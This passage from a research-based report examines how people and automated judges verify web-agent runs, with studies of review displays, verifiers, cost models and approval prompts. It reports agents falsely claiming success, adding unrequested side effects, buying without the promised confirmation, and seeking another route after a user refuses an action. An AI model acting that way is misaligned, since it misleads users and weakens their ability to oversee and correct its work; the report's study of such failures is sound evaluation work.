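The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made.

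| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the gap. Participants also thought aloud while they worked, which lengthened the reviews. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

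### A faster display and the same missed errors

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into Magentic-UI's usual record of steps. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the runs had produced wrong results. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per run.

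The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = c × (average with the new display − average with the old display) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures the spread of the results, and c is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong result took 271 seconds with the old display and 230 with the new one. The difference is −41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62, so g is about −0.65 after the correction. It is negative because the new display was faster.

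| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong result correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Time for all results | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.65 estimate extends from about −1.5 to 0.1, so the data are also compatible with no time saving. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

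We can calculate how many errors the participants found from the averages for each type of verdict. With the old display, they identified 13 of the 24 wrong results and accepted 22 of the 24 right ones. With the new display, they again identified 13 of the wrong results, but accepted all 24 right ones. The improvement from 73% to 77% therefore came entirely from two fewer false rejections. The new display also made participants more confident in the 11 wrong results they accepted.

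A person's verdict is still much more informative than the agent's own claim, though the review takes nearly four minutes. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and reviewers accept 22 of 24 right results and 11 of 24 wrong ones, their approval raises the chance that a run succeeded from 80% to about 89%. A success claim from Kumar and colleagues' stronger system, which succeeded about as often, barely raised that chance.

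The new display may have raised confidence partly because it put green ticks next to requirements the agent was recorded as having met. The researchers added these ticks by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account even where it was false, so reviewers sometimes saw an unverified, false claim marked as if someone had checked it.

### Live pages instead of a long log

HANSEL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, shortens the recording and lets the reviewer use the pages in it. They first had two people label the steps in 96 runs. The runs averaged 12.3 steps, but only 3.1 were needed to trace or check the answer. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts.

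HANSEL gives the user's question, the agent's answer and the log to a language model, which selects the pages the answer relied on. HANSEL then opens these pages on the live website, repeats the recorded scrolling, clicks and filter settings, and highlights the relevant details in red. In the Detroit example, the reviewer can correct the location on the reconstructed page and immediately see the right listings. Measured against Zhang and colleagues' own labels, HANSEL found 86% of the relevant pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant.

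The study of HANSEL had 14 participants and eight tasks, such as finding a price or sorting a list. Each person used HANSEL for four tasks and, for the other four, a basic display with the answer and source links. The step-by-step log was available in both. Half the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, so they had to fix mistakes as well as spot them.

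| | Basic display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the participant was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct submissions | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The 22% time saving was statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. People using the basic display often repeated the agent's steps by hand, and one kept returning to the log to copy the sorting and filtering steps one at a time. With HANSEL, participants finished half of their correct reviews without opening an outside browser, compared with 2 of 42 with the basic display.

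Participants used HANSEL by remote control over a video call, which made some pages hard to read, so it might save more time in normal use. People at home would probably check less carefully than the participants, who knew they had to be correct and had a researcher watching.

With HANSEL, as in the study of Magentic-UI, users' confidence rose much more clearly than their accuracy. Some users mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and didn't look closely at whether it had carried them out correctly.

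### Why a sensible process is persuasive

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because of the agent's process. One wrote that the process looked "quite reasonable" and that they might have followed a similar one. Another found it logical that the agent had started with the right website and directory.

Failed runs often follow a sensible plan too. An agent that books the wrong dates may open the hotel's site, compare the rates, choose a refundable one and check the total, just as a careful person would. Only the date selection is wrong, and in a flowchart that step would be labelled "select dates" whether the dates were right or not. To find the error, the reviewer has to check what each step produced, rather than whether the step was a good idea.

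A sensible plan is weak evidence that a run succeeded, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 95% of successful runs and 85% of failed runs follow a sensible plan. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, seeing such a plan raises the chance of success only to 82%. An odd plan is much more informative. It occurs in 5% of successes and 15% of failures, so seeing one lowers the chance to 57%. Some participants did well by spotting this kind of problem. One correctly rejected a result after noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required.

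Visible evidence can have the same effect as a sensible plan. One participant accepted a wrong result because the display showed the information they would have relied on themselves. Others checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. An agent can multiply correctly but start with the wrong ticket price.

Reviewers may also assume the agent will fix its own mistakes. In three of Zhou and colleagues' trials with a cooking game, participants saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the first error because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

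Participants felt lost when they saw requirements without the steps around them, so leaving out the steps doesn't solve the problem. A better approach is to write down the requirements before opening the recording, then look for a screenshot taken after the relevant action that shows whether each one was met, such as a page that shows 12 and 14 March after the agent has selected the dates.

### Checking a purchase instead of an answer

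Most of this evidence comes from information tasks. In the second and third Magentic-UI studies and the whole HANSEL study, people checked answers to questions. The pizza task came closest to a purchase, but it ended at the cart, and the researchers did not report how long people took to check it.

Zhou and colleagues timed 48 people supervising simulated agents, including one that filled a shopping cart in eight steps, with no payment made. Across the shopping, image-editing and cooking tasks, participants spent an average of 32 seconds confirming results and 22 seconds locating errors, out of a total of 247 seconds. The agent was working for most of the remaining time. These averages combine checks during the run with checks at the end, and nearly every run contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

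In two of the hotel-booking trials in their smaller study with existing agents, the participant failed to identify an error. Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as an error. For example, an agent might choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections. Whether that is an error depends on whether the user finds the extra cost acceptable, so watching the recording more carefully wouldn't settle it.

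Shortening the recording is also riskier when a run involves purchases. HANSEL instructs its model to discard abandoned plans, which is sensible when the user only wants to know where an answer came from. In a booking run, however, an abandoned plan could include a first reservation that went through after the agent gave up on it. The summary could also omit a newsletter sign-up because it is irrelevant to the answer. A reviewer looking for side effects would need the pages that such a summary removes.

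### Review time against task time

A large annotation project gives a rough idea of how long it takes to review a whole recording. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) report 212.5 hours of review for 850 recordings of computer tasks, or 15 minutes each. The recordings last 166 hours in total. If that total covers the same 850, as it appears to, they average 11.7 minutes each, and the review took about 1.3 times as long as the task.

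The 15 minutes was probably allotted rather than measured. The contractor that supplied the reviewers reported exactly 0.25 hours for every recording, although some tasks had far more steps than others. The recordings also show people rather than agents doing the tasks. An agent may be slower, and its failed attempts could add to what a reviewer has to check.

The reviewers also only had to check whether a recording failed to satisfy a closely related instruction that annotators had deliberately made different, and they confirmed the mismatch in all 850 cases. Someone reviewing an ordinary run doesn't know whether it contains an error.

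Two other review stages reportedly took 1.7 and 1.2 hours per recording, bringing the total for all three to 3.15 hours, about 16 times the length of the average recording. Those stages were part of producing a benchmark, so a private user would not need to do all of that work, but the times suggest that 15 minutes is a low estimate for a thorough review. Zhang and colleagues took about 20 hours to label 96 much shorter runs, or 12.5 minutes per run, although they had to classify every step and not just decide whether the run had succeeded.

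At the ratio of 1.3, reviewing a hotel booking that takes 12 minutes by hand would take more than 15 minutes, so the user would have saved time by booking the room themselves. A user with one specific question can often skip most of the recording. Searching a text log for a mobile number might take 20 seconds, and counting the hotels that the agent opened before booking might take a minute. If the recording consists only of screenshots, the user could have to look through every page with a form just to find the mobile number.

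## Automated judges of recorded runs

Reviewing a whole recording can take a person longer than doing the task, so it would help to have software review it instead. An automated judge uses a language model to decide whether a run succeeded, based on the user's request and the recording of the run. Some judges can also inspect the live state, for example by opening the account after the run.

An automated judge that sees only the recording lacks the same information as a person reviewing it. If the judge can also open the bookings list, it can find a second reservation that the recording doesn't show, but the user then has to give another program access to the account.

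### The starting point in 2025

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents based on four models. Experts labelled each run for success, unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and pointless repetition. The researchers compared 12 judges with these labels, mainly on precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed.

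Side effects were much harder to detect. A judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, flagged 71% of the runs with side effects when given a text outline of the final page. But only 7% of its warnings were correct, or about 13 false alarms for every real side effect it found, so a user would soon stop reading the warnings.

Some of the judges' mistakes were simple. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart, accurately reported that it had done so, and stopped. The judge wrongly concluded that the agent had bought the cereal.

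### The Universal Verifier, step by step

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase presented the Universal Verifier, a judge that works from the recording alone. For the hotel booking, it would proceed roughly like this:

1. A model turns the request into a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, before it has seen anything of the run. One criterion might cover the dates and another the cancellation terms.
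2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. The verifier keeps the best few for each, so the calendar and the confirmation page would probably go with the dates.
3. The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the selected screenshots. A discrepancy can expose an invented claim. If the agent's text and the screenshots disagree, the screenshots count.
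4. A separate pass looks for side effects that no criterion covers, such as added insurance.
5. The verifier gives the run its outcome label, success or failure.

The separate process score comes from the rubric:

process score = points earned / points available

A criterion counts only if it applies to the run. For example, a user might ask for a cheaper room only if the preferred one is full. If the preferred room is available, the criterion for the cheaper room is left out of both numbers.

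Writing the rubric before scoring the run keeps the model from choosing criteria that the agent has already met, as it tended to do in an earlier version that wrote and scored the rubric in one step. Models also invent requirements. For a task about finding a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, an old rubric required ticket prices and links that the user hadn't requested. A good run failed under that rubric with 5 points out of 9, but passed under the improved one with 5 out of 6. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of their improvement to better rubrics.

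Selecting screenshots for each criterion helps the verifier check small details in long runs. In one case, it caught an agent reporting that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, when the page the agent had opened gave 2.8%. The side-effect pass caught an agent that was supposed to compare two shops' shipping costs for a coolant sensor but also put the sensor in a cart.

All this takes a lot of computing. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed about 65 language model calls, though many can run at the same time.

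### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two earlier judges.

| | In-house set: false acceptance | In-house set: false rejection | Browserbase set: false acceptance | Browserbase set: false rejection |
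|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |

The earlier judges used older models. When the researchers gave WebVoyager's judge the same model as the Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2, its false acceptance rate on the in-house set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false rejection rate rose from 24% to 44%. A better model therefore accounts for much of the drop in false acceptances. The Universal Verifier's design seems to help mainly by limiting the rise in false rejections.

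To compare the verifier with people, Rosset and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The verifier agreed with the Browserbase labels on 88% of runs. Most of these runs had failed, so two judges who often said "failed" would have agreed on about 72% by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.58. The human annotators' kappa with each other was 0.53 to 0.57, so the verifier agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

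The 8% and 31% figures use labels that the Browserbase annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators had also judged every run beforehand, and they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments after seeing the verifier's output. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. Against the original labels, the verifier's false acceptance rate was 5%, but its false rejection rate was 62%.

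The annotators may have changed their minds because the verifier found real errors. One annotator described a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the same list. Annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation, and a test in which everyone sees the verifier's reasoning can't separate these two effects.

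The sets are also small. The published rates imply that about 17 of the 106 Browserbase runs were successes under the later labels, so the 31% is about five rejected runs. The false acceptance rate on that set is somewhat more reliable because it is based on about 89 failures.

### Judges that inspect the live state

VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong presented in October 2026, can gather its own evidence. It can inspect the recording, the current screen, and stored data such as files and databases. If the screen shows an edited note, for example, VeriCUA can read the file to check whether the agent saved it. It can use only a fixed list of read-only commands, and the system compares the stored data before and after the check to make sure the judge hasn't changed anything.

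Unlike the Universal Verifier, VeriCUA inspects the environment before it writes its rubric. For example, a user who asks an agent to save a note doesn't say where the application stores notes, and checking the wrong folder would be useless. VeriCUA can use what it finds to locate evidence, but a requirement can be mandatory only if the user's request justifies it.

VeriCUA then marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. When it has live access, one attested observation of stored data is enough for "met", while "unmet" requires two separate checks that both contradict the requirement. If no mandatory requirement is unmet but at least one is unknown, VeriCUA abstains, much like *AgentEval*'s "unknown" verdict.

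On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge that used the same model but read the recorded observations in a single pass. VeriCUA also accepted slightly fewer of the successful runs, 71.3% compared with 75.0%. It reached a verdict on 78% of the runs and was right on 88.7% of those. Abstentions count as rejections in the 13.9% figure, so some of the improvement may come from declining to decide. The reference labels came from the benchmark's scripts, which Dong and colleagues found to be wrong about some OSWorld runs.

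Live access explains part of this result. In VeriCUA's Android tests, reading files and application data settled cases that the screen alone had left open, without adding false acceptances. VeriCUA's lead was smaller when it had only recordings: on runs from the WebArena benchmark, it was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the next best judge. In 23% of those runs, VeriCUA couldn't settle the question from the recording and fell back on a single-pass verdict.

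A private user could give such a judge the bookings list but not the hotel's database, so its performance would probably fall between these two settings.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, also found that judges do better with access to the environment. They tested judges on 516 runs of 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. Judges that could use tools and inspect the environment had an average F1 score of 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than judges that could only read. (F1 combines precision with the share of real successes that a judge accepts, and a perfect score is 1.) The researchers left shopping and travel out of the search tasks because prices and pages change too quickly for a repeatable test, so their result doesn't show how well a judge would check a current hotel offer.

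The website itself could also track the agent's progress. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built WebStep, a set of ten imitation websites with 1,800 tasks. The sites record meaningful events, such as opening an item or applying a filter, so nobody has to infer them from screenshots. The researchers could compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task and find the last state the two runs shared.

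These records show differences between agents with similar success rates. UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, two small agents, succeeded on 37% and 34% of tasks. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49% of tasks versus 43%), but GUI-Owl was more likely to finish the task once it had found the item (79% versus 74%). Users can get these records only if the website provides them.

### Recordings with swapped instructions

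AgentHorizon, a benchmark that appeared in October 2026, tests whether judges notice small mismatches between instructions and recordings. Lù and colleagues asked people to record pairs of tasks with closely related instructions, then swapped the recordings. For example, one instruction might be to book a hotel from 12 to 14 March and the other from 12 to 15 March. After the swap, each recording still shows a person competently completing a booking, but for the wrong dates. The benchmark contains 523 matching and 850 mismatched combinations of instructions and recordings.

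A judge can't solve this by checking whether the run looks complete. Without the instruction, one model judged about 99% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched it. Judging from only the instruction and the final screenshot was no better than chance.

The best judge was GPT-5.5 with Codex, a coding tool that let it choose which screenshots to open. The 528 hardest combinations were those that three other models often judged wrongly. On these, GPT-5.5 accepted 71.8% of the matching recordings and rejected 90.0% of the mismatched ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two figures, was 80.9%. On the 683 easier combinations, it scored 92.6%.

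GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording, although half the tasks had 121 steps or more. Each verdict cost about $0.40. Tools didn't help every model. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% on the hardest combinations when it received the whole recording at once, but 70.4% when it had to look through it with tools.

Judges were worst at identifying bad side effects, where the run reached the main goal but also did something harmful or risky that the instruction hadn't requested. GPT-5.5 correctly named the problem in 24.1% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 12.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7.3%. In one case, where a message went to the wrong Slack channel, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

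These percentages understate the judges' performance, because a judge that rejected the run but called the problem a misunderstanding is counted as missing the side effect. Of the 301 mismatched combinations in the hard group, 107 involved side effects, and GPT-5.5 failed to reject about 30 of the 301. Even if all 30 involved side effects, it would have rejected 77 of the 107, or 72%. A wrong explanation can still mislead the user. If the judge reports that the agent misread the dates, the user will check the dates and may not find the insurance.

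### A thousand bookings

Suppose agents make 1,000 hotel bookings, of which 100 are wrong. A judge with the error rates from the Browserbase set, 8% false acceptance and 31% false rejection, would sort them like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge sends to a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bookings | 621 | 279 | 900 |
| Wrong bookings | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Total | 629 | 371 | 1,000 |

The share of wrong bookings falls from 10% overall to 1.3% among those that the judge passes. The person has to check 371 bookings instead of 1,000, which at two minutes each takes about 12 hours and 20 minutes instead of 33 hours and 20 minutes. Three out of four of the bookings they check are correct, so they could easily start to assume that the judge flags bookings needlessly.

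How the person checks them also matters. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, reviewers who worked from recordings accepted 11 of 24 wrong results. At that rate, a person would let through about 42 of the 92 wrong bookings. Opening each reservation and comparing it with the request is quicker than reviewing recordings and likely to catch more errors.

In this example, 98.7% of the bookings that the judge passes are correct. This precision isn't comparable with the results in AgentRewardBench, where no judge reached 70%, because precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 200 of the 1,000 bookings were correct, the same judge would pass 138 correct bookings and 64 wrong ones, a precision of 68%.

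### Whether the rates carry over to transactions

The calculation assumes that error rates measured on Fara-7B's test runs also apply to completed bookings. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The false rejection rate may be too low. With the annotators' original labels, the judge would pass only 347 bookings, 5 of them wrong, and send 653 to a person. It would still remove nearly all the errors, but save much less time.

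The tests also provide little evidence about what happens when an agent pays. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, an agent that stops just before a binding step succeeds if the user hasn't given permission to go further. One task asked the agent to buy a face wash on Amazon, and the rubric required it to reach that point and stop. Runs that stop there can't include a lost response after payment or a duplicate order.

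Fara-7B is a small agent, and the mistakes of stronger agents may be harder to spot. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the benchmark's own judge accepted 25% of the Fara-7B runs that the Universal Verifier had marked as failures, and 49% of the GPT-5 runs it had marked as failures. This comparison treats the Universal Verifier's verdicts as correct, so it can't show whether that verifier also accepts more failed runs from stronger agents. If its false acceptance rate doubled too, it would pass 16 wrong bookings instead of 8.

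Finally, the labelled runs probably contained very few side effects. In larger collections of Fara-7B runs on the same benchmarks, the verifier found about one side effect per 100 runs. At that rate, the 246 labelled runs would contain two or three. The 1% and 8% are therefore almost no help in estimating how often the judge would pass a booking with unwanted insurance.

### When the judge makes the same mistake as the agent

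Another objection is that a judge may make the same mistakes as the agent, as a second copy of the same model might. In AgentRewardBench, judges often adopted the agent's mistakes. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was correct, and the judge agreed. In another run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have succeeded. The judge repeated the claim, although no filter was active.

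A judge that is accurate on average can still miss many errors if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong bookings are still pending, and both the agent and the judge read them as confirmed. The judge passes all 20, plus 8% of the other 80, for a total of about 26 wrong bookings instead of 8. A test set without pending bookings would not reveal this problem.

VeriCUA's results suggest that a judge can catch an agent's mistakes even when both run on the same model. The agents and the judge in its live tests all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. It could check files and settings that the agent might never have opened. Shared blind spots may explain some of the remaining 20%, but the study doesn't report how many.

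Choosing a judge from another developer may reduce shared misreadings, but it can't supply missing evidence. If no screenshot shows the ticked insurance box, every judge that has only the recording will miss it. A judge that opens the itemized bill might find the $18 charge.

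## Choosing how much to check

How much to check depends on how long each check takes, how often runs go wrong, and how much harm an unnoticed error would do. It's worth glancing at the bill to catch an $18 insurance policy, but not spending fifteen minutes on the recording. At $30 an hour, that would use $7.50 of the user's time, and most bookings have no insurance to find.

### Does delegating save any time?

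Handing a task to an agent saves time only if

i + c + p × r < h

Here i is the time to instruct the agent, including any signing in, c is the time to check the result, r is the time to repair a run that went wrong, and h is the time to do the task by hand. The share of runs that go wrong is p. All four times are the user's own minutes, so the agent's working time counts only if the user has to watch.

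Short tasks leave very little time for checking. The human testers in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* needed a median of 76 seconds for a first attempt on an unmodified site. Suppose typing the request takes 25 seconds and the user repairs a failed run by doing the task by hand. The best text-based agent failed about 28% of tasks on the unmodified sites, so repairs would take 21 seconds on average. That leaves 30 of the 76 seconds for checking, but the account check described earlier takes more than two minutes. The weakest agent failed 67% of the tasks, which leaves no time for checking. The testers also failed nearly a quarter of these first attempts, so a fair value of h would include the time a person spends finding and fixing their own mistakes.

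People also get faster with repetition. When the testers repeated the same task immediately, their median time fell to 32 seconds. Typing a new 25-second request for each repeat would save almost nothing, but one request can cover many tasks. Suppose a user has 20 similar changes to make. Making them by hand would take about 684 seconds (76 for the first and 32 for each of the others). If the user instead spends 60 seconds writing a single request, 200 seconds checking the changes at ten seconds each, and 64 seconds redoing two that went wrong, the total is 324 seconds, less than half as long. The real saving could be larger, since similar tasks probably take a person longer than exact repeats.

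Longer tasks leave more time for repairs because the result doesn't take much longer to check. A hotel booking looks the same in the account whether the agent compared three hotels or thirty. If booking by hand takes 12 minutes, and the user spends one minute instructing the agent and two checking the result, nine minutes are left for repairs. If each repair takes 15 minutes, delegating would break even with 60% of runs going wrong, as long as the user found every error.

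Signing in can cancel much of this saving. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. On an iPhone, he had to take over and solve several CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated visitors) before the agent could read one dashboard. The browser then stayed signed in, so later tasks on that site should take less of the user's time.

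### What a missed error costs

Once delegating makes sense, the user has to choose a check. The expected cost of a check is

w × t + p × (1 − d) × L

where w is the value of the user's time, t is how long the check takes, d is the share of errors it finds, and L is the loss from an error it misses.

In this made-up example, 10% of runs go wrong and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. A receipt check takes 20 seconds and finds 70% of errors. A review takes four minutes and finds 85%. The table shows the expected cost per run.

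| | Cost of time | Errors missed in 100 runs | Total if a missed error costs $50 | If it costs $122 | If it costs $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 10 | $5.00 | $12.20 | $40.00 |
| Receipt check | $0.17 | 3 | $1.67 | $3.83 | $12.17 |
| Review | $2.00 | 1.5 | $2.75 | $3.83 | $8.00 |

The receipt check is cheaper than the review when a missed error costs less than about $122. This threshold is the extra cost of the review's time divided by the extra share of runs in which it finds an error:

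$1.83 / (0.10 × 0.15) ≈ $122

If only 2% of runs go wrong, the threshold rises to about $611, because the user spends the same four minutes and finds far fewer errors. If 20% go wrong, it falls to $61. So a user who switches to a more reliable agent can reasonably use a quicker check for the same kind of booking.

The detection rates matter just as much, and people can easily overestimate them. In the study of recorded runs by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reviewers identified 13 of 24 wrong results, or 54%. If the four-minute review found that share of errors instead of 85%, the receipt check would be faster and find more errors, and there would be no threshold.

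A user can also do both checks. If the review is as good at finding the errors the receipt check missed as the ones it caught, adding it is worthwhile once a missed error costs more than about $78. If the review finds every error the receipt check finds and half of the rest, adding it is worthwhile only when a missed error costs more than $133.

L should be the loss that finding the error would avoid. If the agent has already paid for a non-refundable room, L may be close to zero even though the mistake cost $396. A longer review afterwards won't help with such errors, so the user has to catch them before the agent pays.

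### Approval before the commit step

An agent can stop just before the commit step and ask the user to approve it. For the hotel room, a useful request would show the hotel and town, the dates, the number of guests, the cancellation terms, the total with taxes, and any extras. Reading this takes perhaps 30 seconds. The user can then reject a non-refundable rate, a total of $418 or a ticked insurance box while backing out is still free.

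The user should read these details on the site's own review page, because a request written by the agent is only the agent's claim and can repeat its mistakes.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approval prompts that ask only whether to allow an action, with no context. It found that the most informative displays, such as a plan or a before-and-after comparison of a file, accompany the rarer kinds of approval. Most prompts in current products show a raw command on one line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo the action. For a hotel booking, the prompt could include the line "Free cancellation until 10 March, 18:00."

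Approval covers only what the user can see at that moment. It can't prevent a second booking after a lost response, make the hotel accept the request, or undo a newsletter sign-up from ten steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a screen that links the proposed action to earlier steps and their combined consequences. Such a screen might warn that the agent has already sent one booking request for the same nights.

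*Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents often look for another way after a user refuses an action, so a refusal doesn't necessarily end the user's checking. If the user rejects a non-refundable room, the agent may find a different hotel, and the user then has to read the new terms from the start.

### Choosing the moment to interrupt

Approval just before payment can still come late in a long task. If the agent chose the wrong dates at the start, it may have spent ten minutes comparing prices for the wrong nights. Zhou and colleagues treated this as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?* (October 2025).

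They had seen users deal with errors in a regular pattern: confirm whether the result looks right, diagnose where it went wrong, correct the agent, and wait while it redoes the rest. Their model estimates the time for each part. If the user last verified step i and will next check after step j, the expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T\*(m − 1)]

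The sum covers every step m between i and j where the first error could occur. T\*(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k, with the later checks in the best places. A program works backwards from the last step and places the checks to minimize the total expected time.

The researchers in the 48-person study described earlier assumed that the shopping task had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right. All eight would then be right about 34% of the time (0.875⁸), and the first four about 59% of the time. Checking after four steps would therefore often reveal an error, and the agent would have fewer steps to repeat than if the user checked only at the end.

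Each participant did all three types of task twice, once with checks during the run and once with a check only at the end. The researchers set the simulated agents' speed and mistakes in advance, which made the two methods easier to compare.

Checks during the run reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing. Each check was 38% quicker on average, since users had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checking during the run.

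Six of the seven runs that each person supervised contained an error. If an agent failed only one booking in ten, most checks during the run would find nothing, so the saving would be smaller and could well disappear. The model also assumes that users recognize an error when they look at it. It counts only time, so a non-refundable payment counts for no more than a few extra clicks. Zhou and colleagues suggest including other factors, such as money, and studying compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

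### Training an agent to stop

An agent that asks for approval has to recognize when to ask. Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-1.5 to do this at critical points, the steps where it should consult the user before acting. They classify each task by three questions:

- Has the user given permission for the irreversible step?
- Does the request contain all the details of the task?
- Has the user supplied the personal information that the site requires?

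If all three answers are yes, the agent fills in the form and submits it without pausing. If the user has supplied everything except permission, the agent fills in every page and asks before submitting. If details are missing, it asks for them instead of inventing them.

Under this scheme, asking the agent to "book" a room does not give it permission to submit the booking. In one example, a user asks for a room on certain dates, and the agent should still ask before submitting. For the hotel request in this report, the agent should also ask for the missing town. A user who doesn't want to be asked before the agent submits has to add something like "you may submit the booking".

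The earlier Fara-7B was trained never to cross a critical point, so the user had to finish every purchase by hand. Fara-1.5 learned to continue after approval, partly by practicing on imitation websites where a wrong click did no harm. The developers also rejected training runs in which the agent crossed a critical point without approval.

The automated tests of Fara-1.5 had no user to answer the agent's questions. When it asked one, it received a fixed reply with instructions to continue without inventing information or crossing a critical point. Its success rates therefore don't show how often it asks when it should.

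### What current agents ask

The help pages of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic describe different rules for payments and messages:

| Agent | Before paying or booking | Before sending a message |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Asks for confirmation in the chat | Asks if the action could be hard to reverse or create a commitment |
| Gemini in Chrome | May hand the final step of a payment to the user; aims to ask before submitting a form | Aims to ask for confirmation |
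| Copilot in Edge | Asks for the user's attention and supervision | Does the same for emails |
| Claude in Chrome | Does not make purchases | Depends on the approval mode |

Letting an agent use a website doesn't approve everything it might do there. In ChatGPT, a user who always allows a hotel's site should still get a confirmation request before the agent makes a booking there.

Claude in Chrome can ask before each action, review its own actions for safety and ask only when needed, or skip approvals altogether. The second mode is the default in the Cowork side panel. Anthropic advises users to watch closely, or consider approving each action themselves, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

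These pages describe what the companies designed the agents to do. Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything, but it bought the $31 eggs without asking, so users who want a firm limit still need a spending cap or a card alert.

### Approval by habit

People who see many approval requests may stop reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents had handled files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little about what the action would do. (Some reports involved both.)

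Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because someone who read every prompt would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Planting known errors, as suggested earlier for sampled bookings, measures attention better.

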